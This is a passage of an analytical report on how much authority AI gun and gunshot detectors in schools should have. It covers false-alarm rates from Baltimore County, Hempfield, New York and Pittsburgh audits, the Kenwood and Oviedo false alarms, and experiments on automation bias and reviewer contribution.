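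3. A warning sounds and a countdown begins. FIA's *Guidance Document on Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems*, from Britain's Fire Industry Association, gives a delay of up to 30 seconds. US rules in J. J. Keller's *Fire detection systems* also set a maximum of 30 seconds, unless employees' immediate safety requires longer and the emergency plan provides for it.
4. Anyone who finds that there is no fire can press a button near the exit to hold off the release. According to *Inspection Testing and Maintenance of Gaseous Systems*, the button usually works only while someone holds it in, so nobody can accidentally leave the system disabled.
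5. If nobody intervenes, the gas flows.

The release is the only step that can't be undone. The countdown before it gives people a chance to leave or stop the release, and the system still works in an empty building at night.

Choosing the length of the countdown is difficult. FIA points out that someone searching for a fire needs a long delay, but wants the gas immediately after finding one. It also notes that letting go of the hold button starts the countdown again. It suggests that a longer timer between the first and second detectors, followed by a shorter one before release, may be the answer.

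The current American edition is NFPA's *Standard on Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2025). NFPA (2024) revised the standard for that edition to let designers omit the delay where waiting would increase the threat to life and property, as it might in a room where workers fill aerosol cans. But a valve must then disable the system whenever anyone is inside, so the system may release gas without delay only into an empty room. NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2026), in force since May, requires a study to verify that people can leave within the exposure limits.

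Under the standard, the machine's authority also depends on the consequences. The marine chapter in the 2023 committee papers forbids automatic gas release in ship spaces larger than 170 cubic metres if it could interfere with safe navigation. Many engines draw air from the room that the gas would fill, so they must shut down first. In a crowded shipping channel, the crew has to weigh putting out the fire immediately against keeping the ability to steer, which may matter more. Automatic release is allowed in smaller spaces.

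A school can copy the agreement between detectors and the rule that more dangerous actions need stricter conditions. It should be more careful with the countdown, because waiting 30 seconds before locking a classroom would lose most of the benefit of an automatic lock. A delay suits a building-wide announcement better. A countdown is also less useful for checking a gunshot alarm than a fire alarm, since people near a server room can often see whether there is a fire, but a guard may be unable to see round the corner to where a shot was heard. A gunman could also press an abort button, so the school should put it at a staffed desk instead of beside an exit.

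### One building, alarm by alarm

Imagine a school with 900 pupils spread evenly over six corridors. It has a guard at a security desk, cameras inside and out, and gunshot sensors that detect both sound and infrared flash. Its classroom doors lock against entry but always open from inside. The school board might set these limits, with times that it would then adjust after drills:

| Alarm | What the system may do alone | What people do | Time limit |
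|---|---|---|---|
| An outdoor camera flags a possible gun | Lock the outer doors against entry | The guard releases or extends the lock | The lock ends after five minutes unless the guard extends it |
| A corridor camera flags a possible gun | Show the guard the video | The guard decides whether to lock any doors | The alarm passes to the deputy head after 15 seconds |
| A sensor detects a bang but no flash | Show the guard the nearest camera | The guard decides whether to lock any doors | The alarm passes to the deputy head after 15 seconds |
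| A sensor detects a bang and a flash | Lock the classroom doors in that corridor | The guard confirms or releases the locks, and decides about the other corridors | The alarm passes to the deputy head after 60 seconds, and the doors stay locked |
| Any alarm that may need a building-wide lockdown | Prepare the announcement | The guard or deputy head approves it | The request passes to the deputy head after 15 seconds |
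| Any alarm that may need armed police | Nothing | The guard or deputy head calls and describes what they have seen | The system never calls by itself |

The corridor camera has less authority than the gunshot sensor because its alerts lack an independent check. The gunshot sensor has a partial check because it requires a flash as well as a bang, though a firecracker may produce both. If one does, the system shuts the classrooms of 150 pupils instead of all 900. If the guard then takes a full minute to release the doors, the mistake confines pupils for a total of 150 pupil-minutes, compared with 900 if the whole building were shut.

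These limits can also delay the response to a real attack. If a gunman draws a pistol in view of a corridor camera, the doors stay open until someone reacts or the first shot triggers the sensor. If neither the guard nor the deputy head answers, the system will not announce a lockdown or call the police. Staff would still have telephones and panic buttons, but the board has to accept the risk of delay to avoid sending armed officers to a false alarm. Another board could reasonably choose differently, especially if its reviewers were often away from their desks. A board can use the act-first inequality to check each row if it can estimate how often that kind of alarm is true.

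Published standards won't settle these choices. According to *Lockdown Procedures and AI*, the American standard for active-shooter programmes sets no threshold for an AI alert, so each organisation must specify which alerts can trigger automatic action and who has authority on each shift.

### How limits can fail

The limits on what a system may do without human approval tend to widen. Ghanem expects that once software can act in seconds, organisations will treat human approval as a bottleneck and eventually remove it. In a school, a year without a false lockdown is almost no evidence of how the system would perform in an attack, though it may look like proof that the system deserves more authority. A supplier can also widen the limits in practice without changing their wording, for instance by releasing an update that makes the detector more sensitive.

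Ghanem proposes making every expansion of the software's permission a formal decision, recorded with the name of the person who made it, and retesting the software after each change of model. A record makes gradual expansion visible but does not stop it. A stronger safeguard would be to let the whole permission lapse each year unless the school board renews it after reviewing every automatic action.

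Supervisors may also fail to use the time they have to abort an action. "Human operators are poor monitors," says the aviation researcher Amy Pritchett in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. They wait for something to go wrong and must then intervene quickly, often in situations they have rarely practised. A school guard may go years without needing the release button. Ghanem recommends drills that measure how long it takes to halt the system, and would not count people as oversight if they lack the time to judge.

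Drills may help, but a school should permit an automatic action only if it could accept the result when nobody is at the desk to stop it. Locking one corridor's classrooms against entry may meet this standard. An announcement that sends 900 pupils into hiding probably doesn't, even if staff have ten seconds to abort it, because on some days nobody will press the button.

The most difficult objection is that the lock may be reversible even though its effects are not. A guard can release a bolt in a second, but that does not undo the experience of pupils who have hidden under desks and sent farewell messages to their parents. The pupils may also phone the police, so an automatic lockdown can bring armed officers even if the system has no link to them. The school would then have delegated the police response to the system without meaning to.

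This objection is much stronger against loud actions than quiet ones. If a classroom door locks silently against entry, the class inside may never notice. The school can reduce the remaining risk by having the guard tell police dispatchers as soon as an alarm proves false. But if the alarm is real, even a silent lock can shut a pupil out in the corridor with the gunman.

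## How often an alarm is true

Limits like these depend on the precision of each kind of alarm. Measuring it requires counting every alarm and finding out what caused each one. Few owners of security sensors do both. Most published figures are instead based on a proxy for true alarms, such as calls to the police or shell casings found in the street.

### Camera alerts in Baltimore County

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the gun-detection system in Baltimore County's schools in autumn 2025, after the police search over a bag of crisps. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators reported that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1 per cent required them to notify the police. The school district had announced in 2023 that it would connect Omnilert's software to 7,000 cameras, a deployment that Campus Security Today's *Maryland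 School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) called the largest of its kind in the country. By late 2025 the district had 9,500 cameras.

The figure of less than 1 per cent counts the alerts that reviewers validated, so it can differ from the system's precision, which is the share of alerts that correctly identify a gun. Trained safety staff look at each picture and either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. After a cancellation the district takes no further action, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). If the camera detects a police officer's pistol, the detection is correct, but staff should still cancel the alert. If a toy gun fools the reviewers, the false alarm counts as one that needed the police. If they cancel an alert for a real gun by mistake, the error may never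 be discovered, because nobody investigates further.

The figure is also too vague for precise calculation. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and the number of cameras grew by about a third over the period. Still, 2,000 to 9,000 alerts across about 165 schools over two years come to between 6 and 27 per school per year, which gives a rough idea of the burden. By comparison, the better detector in the earlier worked examples raised one false alarm in ten years.

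The count is most useful for estimating what would have happened without the reviewers. If the software had called the police itself, more than 99 of every 100 calls would have been unnecessary in the staff's judgement. If it had locked the doors instead, the average school would have locked down at least once every two months, by the lowest estimate.

### The Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield

In December 2025 CurvePoint installed its Wi-Fi weapon detector at five doorways of Hempfield Area High School in western Pennsylvania. Skip Smith, the company's chief executive, said the detector had identified concealed weapons in laboratory tests with 95 per cent accuracy and a 4 per cent false positive rate, which he called "great numbers" in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*.

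A 4 per cent false alarm rate would be poor for a school entrance. The superintendent of a nearby district told Reese that at a typical high school, 1,000 students arrive within 20 to 25 minutes. If 4 per cent of them set off a false alarm, staff would have 40 to deal with each morning, or 7,200 over a 180-day school year. If one student brought in a gun that year and the system detected it, about one alarm in 7,200 would be true.

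The accuracy figure doesn't show how often an alarm is true either, because accuracy usually means the share of all judgements that are correct. In a school where almost nobody is armed, a detector that never raised an alarm would score nearly 100 per cent.

The detector did worse at the school than in the laboratory. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), it had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped that, with 95 per cent accuracy, the detector could become the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said Mark Holtzman, the superintendent. By November 2026 the school had switched the detector off. The school will get its money back and still uses walk-through weapon detectors.

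Smith blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. CurvePoint has no date for an operational deployment. Neither Smith nor Holtzman gave TechSpot a count of false alarms or a detection rate for real guns, so the system's precision can't be calculated. But the pilot is good evidence that a vendor's laboratory figures may not hold in a building full of schoolbags, even when the vendor gives them in good faith.

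### Gunshot alerts in New York and Pittsburgh

City gunshot detectors have a much longer public record. New York has more than 2,000 ShotSpotter sensors covering about 90 square miles. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (June 2024) compared alerts with police records from eight months between July 2022 and June 2023. The police counted an alert as a confirmed shooting if there was evidence such as a gun, shell casings, video, a victim or a witness. An emergency call reporting a shooting was also enough.

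By this definition, between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts were confirmed shootings, depending on the month. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13 per cent) as shootings, classified 47 (5 per cent) as unfounded because firecrackers or something similar had caused them, and could not determine whether the other 771 (82 per cent) were shootings.

The police and the company both rejected the auditors' measure. The department replied that officers can confirm only the shootings that leave evidence, according to FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*. SoundThinking, which owns ShotSpotter, called the audit "gravely misinformed" and, according to Smart Cities Dive, argued that it focused on the wrong metrics.

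The police have a point, because a revolver keeps its casings and a bullet fired into the air may leave nothing for an officer to find in the dark. A lack of evidence therefore doesn't settle whether there was a shooting. If the classifications are right, precision in June 2023 was between 13 per cent, if none of the 771 unsettled alerts was a shooting, and 95 per cent, if all of them were. Even the lower figure could be slightly too high, because people who call the police can also mistake fireworks for gunfire. The city could narrow the range by setting off test shots and fireworks at known times, or by thoroughly searching a random sample of sites.

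These figures also cover only the alerts that remain after ShotSpotter's human reviewers have dismissed most of the suspected shots. An automated response would have to act on the unfiltered detections, whose precision is presumably much lower.

Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) is more favourable to the technology. ShotSpotter covers about 19 of Pittsburgh's 58 square miles. The controller's auditors examined how police had closed each alert, and did the same for emergency calls from people who reported gunfire:

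| How police closed the case | ShotSpotter alerts | Emergency calls about gunfire |
|---|---|---|
| No report needed | 45% | 45% |
| Unfounded | 25% | 24% |
| Written report | 16% | 14% |
| Arrest | under 1% | under 1% |
| Other categories | 4% | 7% |

The rest are presumably cases whose outcome the auditors could not identify. For 2018 to 2023, they classed 63 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts as "productive", compared with 61 per cent of calls. But they counted "no report needed" as productive, and that label could cover a real shot that left nothing to write down or a harmless noise. If only written reports and arrests count, the productive share of alerts falls to about 17 per cent, which is within New York's range.

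In an older audit, published in 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported that about 9 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts led officers to evidence of a gun crime. Most of the difference between 9 per cent and 63 per cent may come from what the auditors chose to count.

Pittsburgh's comparison of alerts with emergency calls is more informative than either percentage, because the police applied the same labels to both. A ShotSpotter alert that has passed human review appears to be about as reliable as an emergency call. Police already send officers to such calls, so it is hard to argue that they should ignore the alerts. But a dispatcher can ask a caller what they saw, which isn't possible with an alert.

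Better data may already exist. According to Brooklyn Defenders, a public defence organisation, New York's police had tracked the outcomes of alerts since the pilot began in 2015 but did not publish them for nine years. The New York City Comptroller later refused to register an extension of the contract. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* cites procurement rules and repeats the audit's criticism that the company has an incentive to send too many alerts because it pays no penalty for false ones.

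### Whether the alerts speed up the police

Supporters argue that a system can be worth having even if many of its alerts are false, because it brings help sooner. In New York in June 2023, officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after receiving a ShotSpotter alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for outdoor shootings reported by phone. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is much smaller than the five minutes suggested by public data, which compared ShotSpotter alerts with all critical emergencies, including burglaries.

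Both times start when the police receive the report. Before that, ShotSpotter takes 43 seconds on average to detect the sound, review it and send the alert, so the alert leads to a response only 55 seconds sooner than a call made at the instant of the shot. Most callers take longer to phone, and the police argue that some wait minutes. Nobody phoned about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings that month, so roughly one alert in 28 told the police about a confirmed shooting that they would otherwise have learned of later or not at all.

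In Pittsburgh, the time from report to dispatch was about 63 per cent shorter for ShotSpotter alerts than for emergency calls, as was the time until officers set off. The auditors did not measure when officers arrived. The city had about 200 confirmed gunshot injuries a year both before and after it expanded the system. Burdelski (2025), in *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*, also reports no surge in arrests. Faster help would be most likely to affect whether the wounded survive, which a count of injuries does not measure.

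These times give little support for removing the human reviewers. Police in New York arrive an average of 4 minutes 33 seconds after a gunshot. Without the review, they might arrive up to 43 seconds sooner, but they would also have to respond to all the detections that reviewers now dismiss. Officers already spend about half an hour on each alert they cannot confirm. In June 2023, unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took up 427 hours of officers' time, even counting only one officer per alert.

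### The claim of zero false alerts

Makers of indoor gunshot detectors promise far better results. In 2017, American Security Today's *The Active Shooter Problem and the Gunshot Detection Solution* described the Guardian, a detector from Shooter Detection Systems, as needing "no human interpretation" and producing "zero false alerts". The Guardian alerts only when it detects both the sound of a shot and an infrared flash. According to the article, the company's engineers had found that sound alone caused too many false alerts indoors.

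The article does not name anyone who tested the claim, or give the number of sensors or the hours they ran. The company's chief technology officer has since warned buyers about this kind of problem. Onofrio writes in *Amplifying School Security With Gunshot Detection Systems* that no central body regulates the industry or monitors its marketing claims. Onofrio advises schools to look for certification under the SAFETY Act, an American law that limits a seller's liability if its anti-terrorism product fails in an attack. The Guardian has this certification, which is a good sign that officials from the Department of Homeland Security have vetted the product, but does not give a school a false alarm rate for its calculations.

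Even if the company's records do contain no false alerts, how much this proves depends on how long the sensors ran. If false alarms occur at random and average three in a given period, there is still about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three", under which a period without false alarms shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about three per period. A school with no false alarms in a year can rule out a rate of more than three a year, but not one or two.

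The standard for acting without confirmation is much stricter. In the earlier example of a school with one attack in 1,000 years, acting first made sense if at least 6 per cent of alarms were true. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks would meet this standard only if it raised at most one false alarm in about 75 years. By the rule of three, the maker would need about 225 school-years of records without a false alarm to show this.

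The amount of data is large but not impossible to collect. At 233 square metres per sensor, the coverage given in the British government catalogue, a school of 20,000 square metres would need about 86 sensors. Over 225 school-years, that comes to about 170 million sensor-hours. A maker with a few hundred schools as customers could collect that in a year. Hancock County, West Virginia, is buying a system from the same maker, The Intelligencer reports, but with only eight buildings it would need 28 years to collect as much.

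The records would also have to be complete, because a false alarm that a caretaker silences and doesn't report would be missing from them. Hours when the building is empty are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because nobody is there to drop a tray or set off a firecracker, and a school is occupied for only about a sixth of the year. A software update may change the error rate, so hours recorded under the old version might not count towards the new one. A sensor that has stopped working raises no false alarms, so the maker would also have to show that the same sensors, at the same settings, still detected test shots.

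"Zero" false alarms is a marketing claim until the maker publishes the number of sensors, the hours they ran and who counted the false alarms. The claim may still be true, and a very low rate is plausible because the system requires a flash as well as a bang.

### The shootings that sensors miss

Precision does not measure misses. The clearest example of a miss in a school is the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's software did not flag the gunman's pistol. A spokesman for Metro Nashville Public Schools attributed this to the gunman's position relative to the cameras. Safe Schools for Alex, a school safety group, argues that no camera could have saved the 16-year-old victim, Josselin, in the four seconds it had. A lawsuit over the shooting, filed in May 2026, may reveal more about the system's performance, but its allegations are unproven.

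The software could recognise a firearm when a camera had a good view of one, as it did with the arriving officers' guns. Lowering the threshold would not have helped it detect a gun that no camera could see. Schools can't calculate a miss rate from one shooting, and they will not have enough shootings to do so later. They could estimate it better with staged tests, in which someone carries a replica through the building along routes chosen by an outsider.

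ShotSpotter's contract in New York does set a target for misses. The system must detect 90 per cent of outdoor gunfire, and the parties calculate its score as

alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other sounds).

The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not there was a shot. In Manhattan in 2022, ShotSpotter sent 1,518 alerts, failed to detect 156 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed another 57, which gives a score of 88 per cent for the year. If it had sent another 500 alerts, all set off by slamming car doors, its score would have risen to 90 per cent and met the target.

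A fairer calculation would count only confirmed shootings, both detected and missed. Suppose that between 8 and 20 per cent of Manhattan's alerts were confirmed, as in the months the auditors sampled for the whole city. The system would then have detected between 121 and 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 36 to 59 per cent. This estimate is rough because Manhattan may differ from the rest of the city. Manhattan is also the borough where ShotSpotter did worst. The company blamed noise and dense buildings, and has since moved and replaced sensors. By early 2023 the contractual score was above 90 per cent in every borough, but it was still calculated with the same formula.

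Misses matter less than false alarms to the choice between acting at once and waiting for confirmation, because a reviewer can't approve an alert that never arrives. Their main bearing is on whether a school should buy the system and how far to rely on it. The 57 dismissed shootings are an exception, because the sensors picked up those sounds and the software or a reviewer then rejected them. A reviewer strict enough to remove most false alarms will probably reject some true ones too.

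### Which sensors could act without confirmation

The case for automated response is weakest for cameras. In Baltimore County, reviewers thought that fewer than one alert in a hundred needed the police, and the system would have to improve enormously before it could lock a building or summon officers by itself. CurvePoint's Wi-Fi detector is even further from acting by itself, since the company does not yet support its use in ordinary operation.

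ShotSpotter's reviewed alerts are accurate enough to justify sending a patrol car to look, if a city considers the officers' time well spent. The audits do not support sending officers on the assumption that someone has fired a gun, and they report no precision figure for detections that skip review.

Indoor detectors that require both sound and flash are the best candidates for acting without human judgement. The physical reasoning behind them is good, and their makers could collect the necessary evidence within a year or so. Until someone publishes it, a school that lets such a detector lock doors is relying on the maker's word for the false alarm rate. The school can limit that risk by choosing an action that does very little harm if the alarm is false. In the earlier worked example, an action with no immediate harm was justified if only about one alarm in 1,000 was true, so silently locking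 nearby classroom doors could be reasonable on much weaker evidence than calling armed police.

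## Whether a human check catches the errors

Low precision matters much less if reviewers reliably stop false alarms. In Baltimore County's schools they appear to stop nearly all of them, since fewer than 1 per cent of alerts go on to the police. But in the county's best-known false alarm, armed officers arrived after reviewers had already rejected the alert. Human review can therefore fail even when the reviewer is right, if the decision does not reach the people responding.

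### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting on a bench at Kenwood High School with some teammates and a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
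| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because the school day is over |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

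Omnilert offers to check pictures for its customers, but the district's account doesn't mention the company doing so. The software generated the alert automatically, and the district's safety staff were the first people whose job was to judge it. They made the right decision within about two minutes.

The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district sends alerts and cancellations to staff outside the safety office "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general's report warns that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook a text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after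 the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

The principal in effect acted as a second reviewer, although nobody had asked for a second decision. Watching the video and trying to reach the safety office were sensible steps, but the picture was misleading. According to the inspector general, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

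The police department could in principle have stopped the response too, since one of its officials had helped to cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it. But the school resource officer called the precinct outside the alert system, and the precinct sent officers even though the alert had been cancelled. By then the doubtful picture was being reported as a suspicious person with a weapon. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, WMAR reports.

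When unchecked alerts go to many people, someone will probably act on a false one eventually. If the district's software raised 2,000 false alerts and each went to 15 people, there would be 30,000 chances for this to happen. Even if recipients called the police only once in every 10,000 chances, the district could expect three unnecessary calls.

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that when something goes very badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year. The first recommendation deals most directly with what went wrong. Training is harder to assess. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system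 on, but it gave the investigators no attendance logs, so they could not confirm this. It has since retrained all administrators.

The investigators found no evidence that the software, which does not take race into account, discriminated by race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part, and doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding about the software does not settle whether he is right, because a person decided to report the alert.

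### The clarinet in Oviedo

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software raised a false alarm about a pupil in a corridor of Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the potential threat and alerted the police. The school went into a "Code Red" lockdown. The principal's letter to families said that the pupil's behaviour had "triggered the Code Red to activate", which leaves unclear whether a person or the system started the lockdown.

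The pupil was carrying a clarinet. He wore camouflage and a tactical vest and held the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). He was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. Many school staff would have known about the dress-up day, but a reviewer at the company probably didn't.

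An officer searched classrooms and found no suspect or sign of a disturbance. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review, the weapon might be a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). He went to the band room, where pupils were hiding, and found the suspect, a boy with a clarinet. Accounts differ on whether the closer review used the original image or the school's other camera footage. If it used the original image, a little more time was enough to correct the mistake.

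At Kenwood, the correct judgement came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived but did not reach him. In Oviedo, it came after the lockdown had begun but reached the officer before he met the pupil, and the officer only questioned the pupil. The pupils had still spent that time hiding, even though there was no gunman.

ZeroEyes denies that its reviewers made a mistake. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, told The Washington Post. He said the picture strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", and that school officials want to hear of anything that leaves "a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent also told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the system had worked as intended. Ciullo agreed, and criticised the district only for not telling families about the military costume.

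This policy is coherent, and the threshold rule from the earlier discussion of costs shows what it implies. Suppose that one in 100 of the alerts reaching a reviewer is true, so the odds against a threat are 99 to 1. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer should approve any picture with a likelihood ratio above 99 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.01, which means approving an alert unless a harmless object is at least 100 times likelier than a gun to produce the picture. Few of the software's false alarms would fail this test, and a clarinet held like a rifle certainly wouldn't. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful, the reviewer should approve an alert only if a gun is at least about as likely as a harmless object to produce the picture.

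A rational reviewer may therefore approve many false alarms. But a reviewer who forwards every doubtful image will forward some pictures of harmless objects, such as clarinets, so this policy is incompatible with the company's promise of zero false positives.

Chad Marlow of the ACLU gave The Washington Post a less flattering explanation. He argued that when a computer flags a gun and indicates that seconds may be critical, the reviewer will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". The Oviedo case cannot show whether the reviewers followed a deliberate policy or deferred to the machine under pressure, because they would have approved the alert either way. Two reported failures also can't show how often reviewers fail, since journalists rarely hear about alerts that reviewers correctly dismissed.

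### Why people follow a mistaken machine

Experiments can separate these explanations, because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. Skitka's *Automation* describes five that her group ran for NASA. In the first, 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. Skitka's group told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

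The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the gauges and map without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

These students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They were more likely to follow bad instructions if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

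Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. A person with a good machine can therefore do better than a person alone while being poor at catching the machine's mistakes. This may be acceptable for a pilot, but it is much worse for a school that employs a reviewer mainly to catch those mistakes.

The next experiment tested whether a second person would reduce these errors. In it, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs followed as many false instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the students working alone. On average, they followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. The co-pilot in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems and couldn't concentrate on checking, but a deputy head who receives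 an alert during a lesson has the same difficulty.

The same experiment tested three forms of training:

| What the students learned | False instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to rely on such aids too much, in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Only the last form, explaining how people go wrong, made a statistically significant difference. It cut the errors by about a third, although these students still followed more than 40 per cent of the false instructions. Ordering students to check did not significantly reduce the errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Retraining in Baltimore County might therefore help more if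 it used the Kenwood messages to show staff how someone could overlook the cancellation, rather than only repeating the procedure.

The remaining three experiments tested whether people follow false instructions because they trust the computer over the gauges or because they don't look at the gauges. The students read about a conflict between a computer and traditional gauges in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station, and were told how reliable each source was. With both pieces of information in front of them, they showed no general preference for the computer and tended to choose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the earlier errors probably came from failing to check. A screen that shows contrary evidence beside the alarm may therefore prevent errors that an instruction to look for it does not.

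But the students did prefer acting to doing nothing. In the power station experiment, either the computer or the gauges recommended an emergency shutdown while the other reported no problem. The students chose to shut down in nearly 70 per cent of cases, whichever source recommended it. The preference was stronger when failing to shut down could release radioactivity. In the car experiment, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

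A gun alert resembles the power station with a possible leak. If the reviewer does nothing, people might die, while the harm from approving falls mostly on people the reviewer will never meet. The similarity supports Marlow's prediction only indirectly, because the students were answering questions about imaginary reactors, with nothing at stake and no real pictures to examine. A school could use the same tendency by telling reviewers what a false approval can do to a pupil, just as the car experiment made the danger of acting vivid.

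### Too many false alarms

The students in Skitka's study used an aid that was nearly always right, whereas people who review gun alerts see mostly false alarms, which may teach them to dismiss alerts. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned The Washington Post about this "alarm fatigue".

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or none. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If one alert in 100 were true, a reviewer who approved one in 100 at random would miss 99 per cent of the real guns.

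Baltimore County's reviewers can see the picture, so they can do far better than this, but the proportion of alerts they reject doesn't show how much better. Reviewers would forward fewer than 1 per cent of alerts if they were careful and almost every alert were false, but also if they were tired and had stopped expecting a gun. To find out whether they are catching real guns, the district would have to mix pictures of real guns into the alerts and count how many the reviewers caught.

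Airport security is a closer comparison because screeners also look for rare weapons in pictures. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested working screeners from two international airports. Some had no aid, some had a machine that marked suspected explosives for them to judge, and some had a machine whose alarms they could not overrule. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the machine improved only their detection of bare explosives. For screeners with less than a year's experience, it improved detection of both.

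In the experiment, people and machines together detected the most explosives when the machine's alarm was final, though with slightly more false alarms. A screener who can clear an alarm will sometimes clear a true one. Airports can accept the extra false alarms because the response is another bag check, which delays a passenger by a few minutes. The experiment supports automatic action of that kind, but not sending armed officers on the basis of a machine's alarm alone.

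### How much a reviewer contributes

A reviewer may approve every alert because each one is convincing, or because approving has become a habit. In either case the machine has in practice made the decision. Douer and Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification model to measure how much of a joint decision comes from the person. Their measure is

human share = uncertainty about the action once the machine's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the action beforehand.

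Both uncertainties are measured as entropy, a quantity from information theory. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the highest possible with two outcomes. If the machine's output fully determines what happens, no uncertainty remains once the output is known, so the person's share is zero. The share is 100 per cent if knowing the output does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

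Suppose a camera system examines 1,000 scenes and flags 100 of them. A reviewer approves some of the flagged scenes, and nothing happens in the other 900. With these invented figures, the formula gives:

| Alerts approved, out of 100 | Uncertainty beforehand (bits) | Uncertainty once the machine's output is known (bits) | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.453 | 0.029 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 35% |
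| 1 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 71% |

The first reviewer has full formal authority but contributes almost nothing. The last reviewer, who approves about the same share of alerts as Baltimore County's staff, largely determines whether an alert leads to a police response. A school could calculate the figure from its own logs if they recorded how many scenes the software examined and how many it flagged.

A reviewer with a large share is not necessarily a good one. Someone who approved 50 alerts by tossing a coin would also score 35 per cent, because the formula measures only influence. Checking whether that influence removes errors requires comparing the reviewer's decisions with the truth.

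Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their main calculations by assuming a rational person who knows how reliable the machine is and judges different evidence from the machine's. They measure the ability of both by d′, the sensitivity measure used earlier for sensors. If the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times the person's, the share is close to zero. If the machine's d′ is less than a third of the person's, the person determines almost everything. When the two are equal, the person's share is about 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little reason to change their mind.

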